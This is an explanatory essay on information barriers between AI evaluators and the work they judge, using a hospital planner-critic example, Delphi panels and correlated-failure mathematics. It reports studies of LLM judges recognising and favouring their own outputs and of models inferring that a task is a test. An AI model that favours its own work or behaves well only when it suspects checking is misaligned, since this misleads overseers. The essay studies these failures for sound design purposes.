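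A designer could try to avoid this by running the model again without the working. But the output might differ by chance, and an unchanged output would show only that the working made no visible difference in that case, since different working might have changed the answer.

ADEPT-50 applied the same cautious policy to its human users. It gave each new file the highest classification, and all the categories, of any file the user's job had opened since log-in, so the labels on new files could rise during a session but never fall. Landwehr explains that harmless files could end up with labels that were too high, and staff would probably have to lower them routinely. Mistakes and deliberate leaks would then be harder to notice among the legitimate changes. An AI agent that works for hours in one context has the same difficulty, because everything it writes after reading one confidential file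 becomes confidential too.

A summary therefore carries the label of its source even if it contains nothing secret. If a model summarises 300 patients' complaints for the critic without naming anybody, the critic is still not allowed to read the summary until someone or something with authority to lower its label releases it. The barrier then depends on how reliable that step is.

A hospital employee could read and approve each summary, but this takes time, and she might become careless after approving hundreds of harmless ones. A simple program could check the summary if it had a fixed format, such as the number of complaints in each of ten categories. Landwehr expected automated methods to work for highly formatted information, but doubted that anyone could build a program to sanitise every kind of document. Another language model could check free prose, but it would have to read the summary,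 so its approval would carry the same label as the summary. The hospital would then be relying on its own decision to trust that model.

Short answers limit the damage if the release step fails. A yes or no can reveal at most one bit, and a score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places can reveal less than seven bits, because it has only 101 possible values. But twenty yes-or-no answers together can distinguish more than a million possibilities (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so the system also has to limit how many questions a role may ask.

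Goguen and Meseguer thought it unnecessarily dangerous to exempt trusted components from the rules entirely. They preferred to specify precisely how such components may interact with the rest of the system, and then verify that they comply. For the hospital's plan, the release step might accept exactly ten numbered steps, each with an action, a server and a date, and reject any other text. This would remove a comment that explains why the planner dropped the safer method. The critic might still infer the reason from the steps. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly chose not to address this kind of inference.

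## Working out what was withheld

The release step in the hospital's system can delete the planner's explanation from the plan, but the critic may still infer it. Premise 3 then fails, because it requires that the other party cannot infer what the barrier withholds.

Unlike a leak, an inference uses only information that the party was allowed to see. A reviewer who recognises a laboratory from its equipment has broken no rule, and the institution can't tell from its access records what she has learned. An institution that discovers a leak can close the channel, but to prevent an inference it has to show people less, which may mean removing information they need.

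### How harmless clues add up

Suppose the hospital has heard in confidence that the company behind its old database is about to close, and it tells the planner but not the critic. The plan never mentions the company, but it has two slightly unusual features. It copies every record in a single weekend instead of in stages, and it has no step for returning to the old database if the copy fails.

Suppose also that a closure lies behind 10% of migrations. Each feature appears in 70% of the plans that respond to a closure and in 10% of other plans, and within each group the two features are unrelated. Out of 1,000 plans, the critic could then expect these numbers:

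| | Closure | No closure | Probability of a closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Plans that copy everything in one weekend | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| Plans that also have no way back | 49 | 9 | 84% |

Either feature alone leaves the critic unsure, but together they make a closure very likely. A designer who checked each step separately could reasonably approve them all and still reveal the secret. The calculation depends on the features being unrelated. If every plan that copied the records in one weekend also lacked a way back, the second feature would add nothing and the probability would stay at 44%.

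The test from the previous section would not detect this problem. If the hospital changes the planner's working but keeps the ten steps the same, the critic's context does not change, so the barrier passes.

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) studied systems in which several AI agents each hold part of the data. In one example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, a second knows which medical products each customer bought, and a third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that a customer named John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. They can then infer that he is probably worried about his heart, although no single answer reveals this.

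The researchers built 119 scenarios, which included both secrets and harmless facts that a user could legitimately piece together. They gave the attacking agent a correct plan for combining the answers, so the results approximate a worst case. The ranges below cover three models that played the agents holding the data.

| How the agents decided whether to answer | Secrets the attacker failed to learn | Harmless facts the user could piece together |
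|---|---|---|
| Each reasoned step by step about its own data | 31.1–70.5% | 63.6–68.9% |
| Each also estimated what the questioner knew and wanted | 88.8–96.6% | 52.9–61.6% |
| All shared their past questions and answers, and any one could refuse | 86.5–89.9% | 66.3–70.2% |

Sharing past exchanges protected most secrets without making the system less useful. But the agents had to see one another's conversations, so the designers relaxed one barrier to protect what the others withheld. Some of the gain came from letting any one vote veto an answer. A single agent that voted several times under this rule protected 81.1–97.1% of the secrets, though it allowed fewer harmless answers than the agents that shared.

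### Identifying a writer

Peer reviewers sometimes recognise an anonymous author, and programs can do the same on a larger scale. *Cracking double-blind review* (Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained on papers from a large preprint server. It combines a small language model's analysis of the text with a count of the names in the bibliography. The program correctly identified an author of 73.4% of the papers from among 2,070 candidates.

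The program was right 60.5% of the time when given only the first 512 words of a paper and its bibliography. With the bibliography alone, it was right 54.3% of the time, which fell to 43.3% when the researchers removed authors' citations of their own work. NeurIPS tells authors to cite their earlier papers as if somebody else had written them, but their names still appear in the bibliography and remain a useful clue.

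Prolific authors were easier to identify. In a test with 226 candidates, accuracy was 81.6% when the researchers used more than 200 papers by each author and 62.5% when they used 25. This supports the concern that blinding fails most often for established authors, who have usually published more. But all 2,070 candidates in the main test were prolific, with about 100 papers each on average. The program also chose from a fixed list that always contained a correct answer, and reviewers have no such list.

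In *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models* (2025), Huang, Murakami and Grieve rely on the text alone to identify an author. They train a separate language model on each candidate's known writing, then attribute the disputed text to the candidate whose model best predicts its words. They report that this method matches or beats the best earlier ones on several standard tests.

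Newer AI agents can also search the web for a person who fits the facts in a text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues collected profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then correctly named 226 of them (67%), and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

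These users had not tried to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most anonymous people. The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appears to have identified nine of the scientists correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no name for the rest. Nobody could fully verify these matches without the scientists' help.

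Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could use the same clues, but would need hours for each person. The low price matters for barriers that aim to limit disclosure, because text that was safe to release when searching was expensive may become identifiable later, and the hospital cannot take it back. Deleting a patient's name from the sample data in step four of the hospital's plan may no longer protect her if the data still contains her age, rare illness and home town.

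### Facts a model has pieced together in training

In all these cases, the clues are in material the evaluator receives. A language model may also have learned the withheld fact from clues scattered through its training data. If so, leaving the fact out of the model's context will not withhold it.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) was an early demonstration of this ability, which it calls inductive out-of-context reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training the existing model further on their own examples. These gave distances and directions between familiar cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no example included that fact, and every familiar city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the place it helped to locate. When asked afterwards which city each code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average. It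 could also use what it had learned, for instance to choose a typical food of the hidden city's country.

The model had no distances in its context when it answered, and the researchers did not let it reason in writing first. A model without the extra training essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its context. In another task, the researchers trained models on single coin flips and asked how biased the coin was. To tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, a model must combine at least 122 flips. The probabilities the models gave were enough to identify the coin they had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4.

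Performance was unreliable on harder tasks, and the researchers thought that models at the time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. That judgement is now old, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4, which already did better than GPT-3.5. The experiments also used purpose-made training data, whereas ordinary data contains many irrelevant documents.

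The hospital could run into this problem if it fine-tuned its critic on past plans after deleting every mention of the failing company. The critic might still learn which company it was from the prices, dates and software versions in those plans, and inspecting the critic's context would not reveal this.

### Whether a model recognises its own work

When one model fills both roles, the critic is judging its own model's work. In a fresh-session review, the critic is not told this but may be able to work it out.

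In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave models pairs of news summaries and asked each model which one it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, when the other summary came from a person or one of two other models. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time. The researchers also measured self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above other output of equal quality. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

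In *Know Thyself?* (2025), by contrast, ten more recent models consistently failed to identify their own text and tended to attribute text to the GPT or Claude families regardless of its source. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this disagreement. In the earlier study, models did much worse when they saw one summary at a time instead of a pair, and a critic, too, usually sees only one plan.

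Self-preference does not depend only on recognising a style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied cases in which a judge had answered a reading question wrongly and another model had answered it correctly. When they replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, the judge recognised the answer as its own less often and wrongly preferred it less often. They then had the judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the same style. They expected this to reduce self-preference further, but recognition and self-preference both increased. With no difference in style, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with.

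Some apparent self-preference is probably poor judgment on hard questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier studies, including the two on summaries and synonyms, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* When a judge had preferred its own wrong answer, they replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often preferred the replacement too, which suggests that they found the question hard and chose badly. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance under this comparison, but some self-preference remained.

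Those experiments mostly used older models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent ones on 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight models did this, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for one Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

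The researchers then repeated 200 of the questions with every answer labelled by model. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding the names had not reduced it. The study cannot show whether a judge favours an answer because it is its own or because it agrees with the medical opinions in it, and physicians have not finished checking which rankings were right. If agreement is the main cause, better anonymisation will not help, because the judge would hold the same opinions even if it had never seen its own answer.

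### What a finished plan reveals

Even a plan with no name on it contains evidence about the role that produced it. The hospital's critic might use clues such as these:

| Feature | In the hospital's plan | What the critic might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Wording and layout typical of one model | Which model wrote the plan |
| Comments | A note in the copying program marks a line as temporary until March | The planner expects something to change in March |
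| Ordering | Billing records move before appointments | The planner put income ahead of patients' convenience |
| Omissions | No step for returning to the old database | The old database will soon be unavailable |

A comment that openly states the planner's reason is a leak, and the release step can remove it. A third party can also disguise the code's style. When Mahbub and Feng rewrote programs in a different style without changing what the programs did, judges became less able to recognise their own code and more accurate at picking the better program.

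The ordering and the omissions are harder to hide, because they are part of what the critic has to judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 items from the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. The models wrote nothing, so their selections contained no writing style to identify them by. A simple program still identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A planner that picks ten steps from hundreds of possible ones may be just as recognisable.

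### Measuring how often the evaluator guesses

The direct way to test a barrier is to ask the evaluator to guess the withheld fact. Researchers who run clinical trials do this with patients, who are not supposed to know whether they received the drug or a placebo, and they often summarise the answers with Bang's blinding index:

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know"

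Suppose the hospital asks its critic, for each of 100 plans, whether the planner rejected the safer method because of time or cost, and both reasons are equally common. If the critic is right 55 times, wrong 25 times and answers "don't know" 20 times, the index is (55 − 25) ÷ 100 = 0.30. An index of 0 matches chance, 1 means full exposure, and a negative value means the critic is usually wrong. A critic could have produced these answers by working out the reason for 30 plans, guessing on 50 others and getting half of them right, and answering "don't know" on the remaining 20. With only 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.13 to 0.47.

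The formula assumes there are two possible answers. If the critic had to name one of eight possible authors, guessing would be right one time in eight and give an index of −0.75. The hospital would have to compare the critic's accuracy with one in eight instead.

The timing of the question also matters. Asking about authorship before the review may draw the critic's attention to something it would have ignored, while asking afterward may let the verdict influence the guess. With language models, the hospital can avoid both problems by giving the same plan to two copies of the critic and asking one for a verdict and the other for a guess.

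Researchers should calculate the index separately for each possible truth, as clinical researchers do for the drug and the placebo, because one value alone can mislead. In tests of AI systems, for example, a developer may try to hide from a model that a task is a test, because the model might behave well only when it believes someone is checking. But the model may infer it from invented company names, unusually tidy files or a suspiciously convenient temptation. If the model answers "test" in 90 of 100 tests, the index is 0.80, which alone would suggest a serious failure of blinding. If it also answers "test" in 90 of 100 real tasks, the index for those is −0.80, and the model cannot tell the two apart. Suspecting a test so often could still affect how it behaves in both.

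GPT-4 showed a habit of this kind when Panickssery and colleagues gave it one summary at a time. It very rarely said that it had written any of them, including its own. A test that used only GPT-4's own summaries would have greatly understated its ability to tell them from others'.

### Whether a correct guess changes the verdict

If a barrier exists to protect a secret, a correct guess causes the harm it was meant to prevent. If the barrier exists to prevent bias, someone could object that the index measures the wrong thing, because a critic may guess the planner's reason and still judge the plan as it would have without guessing.

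*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges favoured their own outputs more strongly when they recognised them, especially when the outputs were programs. Comparing verdicts from evaluators who guessed correctly with verdicts from those who did not cannot establish that recognition caused the preference, because a judge may be more likely to claim an answer as its own if it already approves of it.

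A better test assigns the belief at random. Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own story selections with other models' selections that the same judge had scored almost equally. They presented every selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The same selection scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as the judge's own. The difference was in this direction for all ten judges, and whether the label was true had no significant effect. Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections once the researchers had accounted for quality and excluded two judges whose scores varied too little. Each of those two had given at least 81% of its scores on two neighbouring points of the scale.

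This seems to conflict with the medical study, in which revealing the authors slightly reduced self-preference. The labels may explain the difference, since "your own selection" clearly identifies the work as the judge's, but a judge may not connect a model's name with itself. The medical judges also compared eight answers at once, while the story judges scored one selection at a time.

The hospital could run the same experiment by telling some copies of its critic that the planner was short of time and others that it was short of money, then giving both groups the same plan. If the verdicts match, correct guesses probably do little harm. If they differ, the hospital can estimate the effect of guessing by combining the difference with the guess rates. Suppose that believing the true reason raises the score the critic gives by 0.4 points and believing the false one lowers it by 0.4. With 55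 right guesses and 25 wrong ones in 100, guessing would raise the average score by 0.12 points.

A statement in the context may affect a model more than a private suspicion would, so this experiment could overestimate the harm. The hospital can also alter the clue and let the critic form its own belief, as in the synonym experiment. But an edit may change the quality of the work as well as the clue. Mahbub and Feng checked for this by showing the same edited answers to judges that had not written them. Those judges' preferences changed much less, so most of the effect came from hiding the author rather than from damaging the answer.

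## Anonymous and private judgement in groups

The barriers described so far mostly keep facts from the people who judge a piece of work. A barrier can also separate the judges, so that none knows what the others think. Peer review gave little evidence on this part of premise 1, that withholding information can make judgements more independent. It is also unclear whether a group of separated judges is right more often.

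### How a Delphi panel works

The best-known method of this kind is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation used to question experts without bringing them together. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early experiment. Dalkey and Helmer wanted the most reliable consensus the group could give, so they sent the experts a series of questionnaires and gave them controlled feedback on the group's opinions between rounds.

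In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967), Helmer, writing as Helmer-Hirschberg, explains a version with four questionnaires. Suppose the hospital uses it to ask seven engineers how many hours it will take to copy the appointment records.

1. Each engineer answers alone. Their estimates are 40, 70, 80, 90, 100, 130 and 300 hours.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary without names. The middle estimate is 90 hours, and the middle half of the estimates run from 70 to 130. Everyone may revise, and the organiser asks anyone outside that range to defend their estimate or change it.
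3. The organiser circulates the reasons, again without names. One engineer has written that the old database can be copied only at night. The others may criticise this and revise their own estimates.
4. Everyone reads the criticisms and gives a final estimate. The organiser reports the middle one as the group's answer.

The engineer who said 300 may be the only one who knows about the night-time limit, so asking for her reasons is more useful than discarding her estimate. But the rule also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, because an engineer who moves inside the range no longer has to explain anything. Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that opinions usually converged strongly from round to round, but convergence alone cannot show whether the members learned something or gave in.

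### Anonymity, delayed disclosure and feedback

Delphi combines three measures that a group could also use separately. Anonymity hides who gave each answer. Delayed disclosure hides every answer until all members have answered. Controlled feedback limits what members learn afterwards, for example to a summary and a list of reasons.

Only delayed disclosure prevents the first estimates from influencing one another. If the engineers write on unsigned cards but the organiser reads each one aloud before the next engineer writes, the first card can sway the other six engineers even though nobody knows who wrote it. If they instead sign their cards and the organiser turns them all over at once, no first estimate has affected another, although a junior engineer may change hers after seeing the chief engineer's. Either way, the engineers may all make the same mistake because they had the same training,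 a problem the next section discusses.

Anonymity can reduce deference to rank, but people still respond to others' answers. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes laboratory tests of a version of Delphi in which participants were highly anonymous and exchanged little information. Participants still influenced one another substantially, even on purely logical questions. The groups' final accuracy depended strongly on how likely a question was to attract confident wrong answers.

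Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), reviewed studies that compared Delphi with other ways of combining opinions. Some studies compared it with statistical groups, in which researchers combine members' separate estimates. Delphi did better in twelve of these, worse in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion, it did better in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

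Members of a statistical group also answer without seeing one another's estimates, so Delphi's advantage over such groups must come from a later stage, such as the feedback or the chance to think again. This is evidence against keeping judges apart permanently. Ordinary discussion differs from Delphi in all three measures, so we can't tell from its poorer record which of them matters.

A count of studies also does not show how large the differences were. Rowe and Wright warn that laboratory versions of Delphi differ in important ways from the original concept. Rowe (2001) mentions the choice of panellists and the type of feedback, and suggests that studies may disagree because they tested techniques that were really different.

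### How a group can get worse as its members improve

Suppose a smaller panel of three engineers estimates the copying time, and the true answer is 100 hours. The accuracy of their average depends on how wrong they are individually and on how much they differ:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared difference between the members' estimates and the group's average. The identity follows from splitting each member's error into two parts, the difference between her estimate and the group's average, and the difference between that average and the truth. If you square the sum of these parts and average over the members, the term containing their product disappears, because the members' differences from the group's average add up to zero.

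| | Estimates | Average | Average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates | 70, 90, 130 | 96.7 | 633.3 | 622.2 | 11.1 |
| After unequal influence | 85, 90, 100 | 91.7 | 108.3 | 38.9 | 69.4 |
| If everyone had moved halfway to the average | 83.3, 93.3, 113.3 | 96.7 | 166.7 | 155.6 | 11.1 |

In the second row, two engineers have become more accurate and the third is no worse, but the group's error has grown. The errors in the private estimates were in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. After the engineers influenced one another, no estimate was above 100 to offset the two below it.

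The third row shows that convergence does not have to harm the group. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the average, the average does not change. It changes only when some members have more influence than others, as when the engineer who said 130 hours came down by 30 and the one who said 70 went up by only 15.

Diversity does not by itself make a group more accurate. Estimates of 0, 90 and 200 hours are far more diverse than 70, 90 and 130, but both sets have the same average, so a group that averages its estimates would be no more accurate with the first set.

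### Two experiments on social influence

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people see others' estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, with each student in a separate cubicle. The students answered six factual questions five times each, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and no information about others' estimates for the remaining two. The researchers paid them only for accuracy, so they gained nothing by agreeing.

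Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced diversity without significantly reducing the group's error. The identity implies that the students' average individual error fell. The result looks more like the third row of the table than the second, because the groups as a whole did not become less accurate.

Lorenz and colleagues found a harm to anyone relying on the group. As the students' estimates converged, the truth tended to lie nearer the edge of their range, and the students became more confident although the group was no more accurate. If seven engineers agreed within ten hours because they had copied one another, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right, though a hospital manager who saw it might reasonably trust them more.

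Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) conclude in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* that under some conditions influence produces more accurate group judgements than independence does, challenging the view that accurate groups need independent members. They randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, in which everyone had an equal voice, a centralised network, in which one person had far more influence, or a control group. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food, according to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* Group estimates became more accurate in the decentralised networks and less accurate in the centralised ones.

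### What decides between them

Influence helps when it moves the average towards the truth. If the engineer who said 70 had gone up to 100 and the one who said 130 had come down only to 115, the average would have been 101.7, with a squared error of 2.8, lower than that of the private average. In a decentralised network, this can happen if people who know more revise less. In a centralised one, much depends on whether the central person is right.

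The distribution of first estimates also affects which pattern of influence works better for a group. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with decentralised influence when first estimates were spread fairly evenly around their average, but better with some members having disproportionate influence when most estimates were low and a few were very high.

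That second pattern is common. In a study by Lorenz and colleagues, a few wild guesses pulled students' average estimate of Switzerland's population density up to 2,644 inhabitants per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. An influential member of such a group is probably not one of the wild guessers, so she is likely to draw the others towards a more sensible estimate. An organiser can get similar protection without members influencing each other by using the median estimate, which was 130 in this case.

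Almaatouq and colleagues studied only estimates of positive quantities, and they assumed that any interaction makes influence less equal than it is in a simple average of private answers. Their explanation may not apply to a critic who has to accept or reject a plan.

Lorenz and Becker also disagree less than they seem to. Lorenz's students all had the same access to one another's answers, so their groups resembled Becker's decentralised networks more than the centralised ones. The groups' error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average, but Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to an accident of the design. Most of the students' guesses were too low, and the average they saw was usually far too high, so seeing it moved their guesses towards the correct answer. Each condition included only 24 sets of group answers, so the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

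For premise 1, these results support a barrier between judges until each has answered, but not necessarily afterwards. An organiser can record the private estimates and then let the members learn from one another. If the true answer later becomes known, she can check which round of estimates was closer. If members share only numbers, however, a fact known to one of them may never reach the others, a problem discussed in a later section.

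### When a model knows which answer is its own

Some AI systems use a similar procedure, in which several runs of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) isolated the effect of anonymity in such a system by changing only how the exchanged answers were labelled.

Five runs of the same model first answered each question. Each run then received its own answer and one from another run. In the standard version, the prompt identified which answer was the run's own. In the anonymous version, the prompt presented the two answers in random order as the opinions of two agents. The first answers were private in both versions, so the experiment did not test delayed disclosure.

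When the two answers differed, Choi and colleagues measured how often a run switched to the other answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). Both answers came from the same model, so neither was more likely to be right on average. If the labels made no difference, conformity minus obstinacy should be close to zero.

| Model and test | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
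| Qwen2.5-32B, medicine | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 0.435 | 0.027 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral 7B, school mathematics | −0.302 | −0.157 |

Qwen2.5-32B switched to the other run's answer in 80% of medical disagreements when labels showed which answer was its own, and in 51% without the labels. The labels made models more likely to choose the other run's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test. Both exceptions involved Mistral 7B.

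This is the opposite of the result in the story experiment described earlier, where judges scored a selection higher if its label said it was their own. The tasks may explain the difference, since a judge scoring one selection sees no opposing answer, whereas these runs had just read an answer that disagreed with theirs.

Anonymity did not always bring the measure close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards the other run's medical answers when answers were labelled, and about as far towards its own when the labels were removed. The theory behind the experiment does not predict this reversal, so either the estimate is imprecise or something other than the labels affected the model.

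Choi and colleagues also found that when Qwen2.5-32B answered the medical questions anonymously, the rate at which it abandoned a right answer for a wrong one fell by 64.3%. The rate at which it corrected a wrong answer after seeing a right one fell by only 14.9%.

Overall accuracy nevertheless stayed largely the same across the three models they checked. They argue that this is to be expected, because removing labels gives copies of one model no new evidence about the question. The group's answer was also decided by majority vote, so one run's changed answer often could not affect it.

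Hiding identities could make a group's answers worse if some agents knew more than others. Choi and colleagues gave runs of Qwen2.5-7B different roles, including a doctor and a general assistant. Anonymity reduced conformity to both by a third. But even when the roles were labelled, the other runs followed the doctor less often than the assistant. The two were also about equally accurate when they answered alone. The experiment therefore cannot show what a system would lose by hiding a real expert's identity.

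The bias grew in a second round of exchange. The evidence is less clear for larger groups. According to the paper's main text, bias can compound as the number of peers increases, but in the appendix experiment, bias was lower with four disagreeing peers than with one. The models were small by current standards, so the size of the effect may be quite different in newer ones.

### Pressure from an anonymous majority

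Anonymity does not remove the pressure to agree with a majority. In Solomon Asch's experiments of 1951, people gave a wrong answer in about 32% of the trials in which everyone else had given it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a similar test in which a language model sees the same wrong answer from seven participants, identified only by number, and has to reply without first reasoning in writing. The researchers use this as a baseline to measure the effect of giving the participants identities or giving the model an ally.

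Any conformity in the baseline must come from the answers, because the model has no information about who gave them. A designer who hides names but shows a critic seven matching verdicts is therefore still pressuring it to conform. The order of disclosure matters too. If eight critics write one after another in a shared conversation, the eighth may see seven matching verdicts even though only the first critic judged without seeing any others.

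Making a model ignore its peers is an easy way to help it resist such pressure, but it also prevents the model from learning from them. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) therefore measures two rates. Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is how often it accepts a right answer from them after making a mistake. As the title indicates, methods that reduce conformity trade receptivity for resistance.

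Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the critic is right when it disagrees with its peers. Suppose a new instruction raises the critic's resistance by 10 percentage points and lowers its receptivity by 20. If the critic is right in 70 of 100 disagreements and its peers are right in the other 30, the instruction preserves seven right answers and prevents six corrections. If each side is right 50 times, the instruction preserves five right answers and prevents ten corrections.

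The hospital can avoid part of this trade-off by having two critics score the plan in separate runs and storing both scores before either critic sees the other's. The critics could then exchange unlabelled objections and score the plan again. If one drops a serious objection after reading the other's approval, staff can see the change by comparing its two scores and check whether it had a good reason.

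## Why separated judges can still make the same mistakes

If two critics score the hospital's plan in separate runs, neither can copy the other's mistakes. But premise 4 also requires that nothing else leads them to make the same mistakes. Even in separate runs, both critics may miss a flaw because it is hard to spot, or make the same mistake because they share a misleading source, instruction or training.

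### How hard cases link separate errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied systems that run several separately written programs so that a fault in one need not make the whole system fail. They showed that even programs written in complete isolation will usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The same mathematics applies to critics who work separately.

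Let a flaw's difficulty, θ, be the probability that a randomly chosen critic misses it. Suppose half of the flaws in the hospital's plans are easy (θ = 0.05) and half are hard (θ = 0.55).

1. A single critic misses E[θ] = (0.05 + 0.55) ÷ 2 = 0.30, or 30% of flaws on average.
2. Two isolated critics both miss a particular flaw with probability θ × θ, which is 0.0025 for an easy flaw and 0.3025 for a hard one.
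3. Over all flaws, both critics miss E[θ²] = (0.0025 + 0.3025) ÷ 2 = 0.1525, or 15.25%.

Independence would predict 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%. The difference is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from one flaw to another and equals E[θ²] − (E[θ])² by definition. Rearranging this gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) = 0.09 + 0.0625 = 0.1525

Neither critic affects the other, but a flaw that the first misses has a 92% chance of being a hard one, so the chance that the second also misses it rises from 30% to 51%. Three critics all miss 8.3% of flaws, compared with 2.7% if their misses were independent.

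A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every flaw is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty was unlikely in most applications. They also warned that a low error rate does not imply independence. Critics who each miss only 1% of flaws could all miss the same 1%.

A majority vote can be even less useful than a second opinion. With the same easy and hard flaws, the results would be:

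| Critics voting | Majority misses the flaw | Prediction if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 29.1% | 21.6% |
| 7 | 30.4% | 12.6% |
| Very many | About 50% | About 0% |

Seven critics do slightly worse than one because more than half of all critics would miss each hard flaw, so adding critics makes a majority vote more likely to miss it. The hospital would catch more flaws if it investigated every objection, even one from a single critic, but it would also face more false alarms.

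Extra judges can still help when no case is hard for most of them, but the hospital may need many more than it expects. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five programs voting together would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. If the inputs vary modestly in difficulty, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs.

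### Deliberately different methods

So far, both critics have found the same flaws hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to judges or programmers who use different methods. If θA and θB are the probabilities that critics using methods A and B miss a flaw, the probability that both miss it is:

E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

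The last term, the covariance, is positive if the methods tend to miss the same flaws and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Suppose critic A misses easy and hard flaws at the rates above, while critic B misses 55% of the flaws that A finds easy and 5% of those that A finds hard. Each critic still misses 30% of the flaws overall, but they both miss only 2.75% of the flaws, compared with 9% if their misses were independent.

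Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming such a fortunate combination in a real project. They mention that researchers had calculated the covariance from two sets of experimental data and found it positive in one and negative in the other. The negative result, however, came from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately inserted errors.

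A different method also has to be reasonably good. Suppose the hospital replaces critic B with one that misses 90% of A's easy flaws and 50% of its hard ones. The covariance is still negative, but the pair misses 16% of flaws, slightly more than the 15.25% that two critics like A would miss.

Keeping people apart to preserve their differences can also make shared mistakes harder to catch. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against using separately written versions of the software for its 777 aircraft because this would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements, which every version of the software would have shared.

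### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without communicating, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's output. The Airbus A310 used a two-version form of this in the 1980s. Two programs controlled the wing's slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Some engineers also proposed testing pairs of programs on many inputs and accepting any output on which both programs agreed. This would be safe only if the two rarely made the same mistake.

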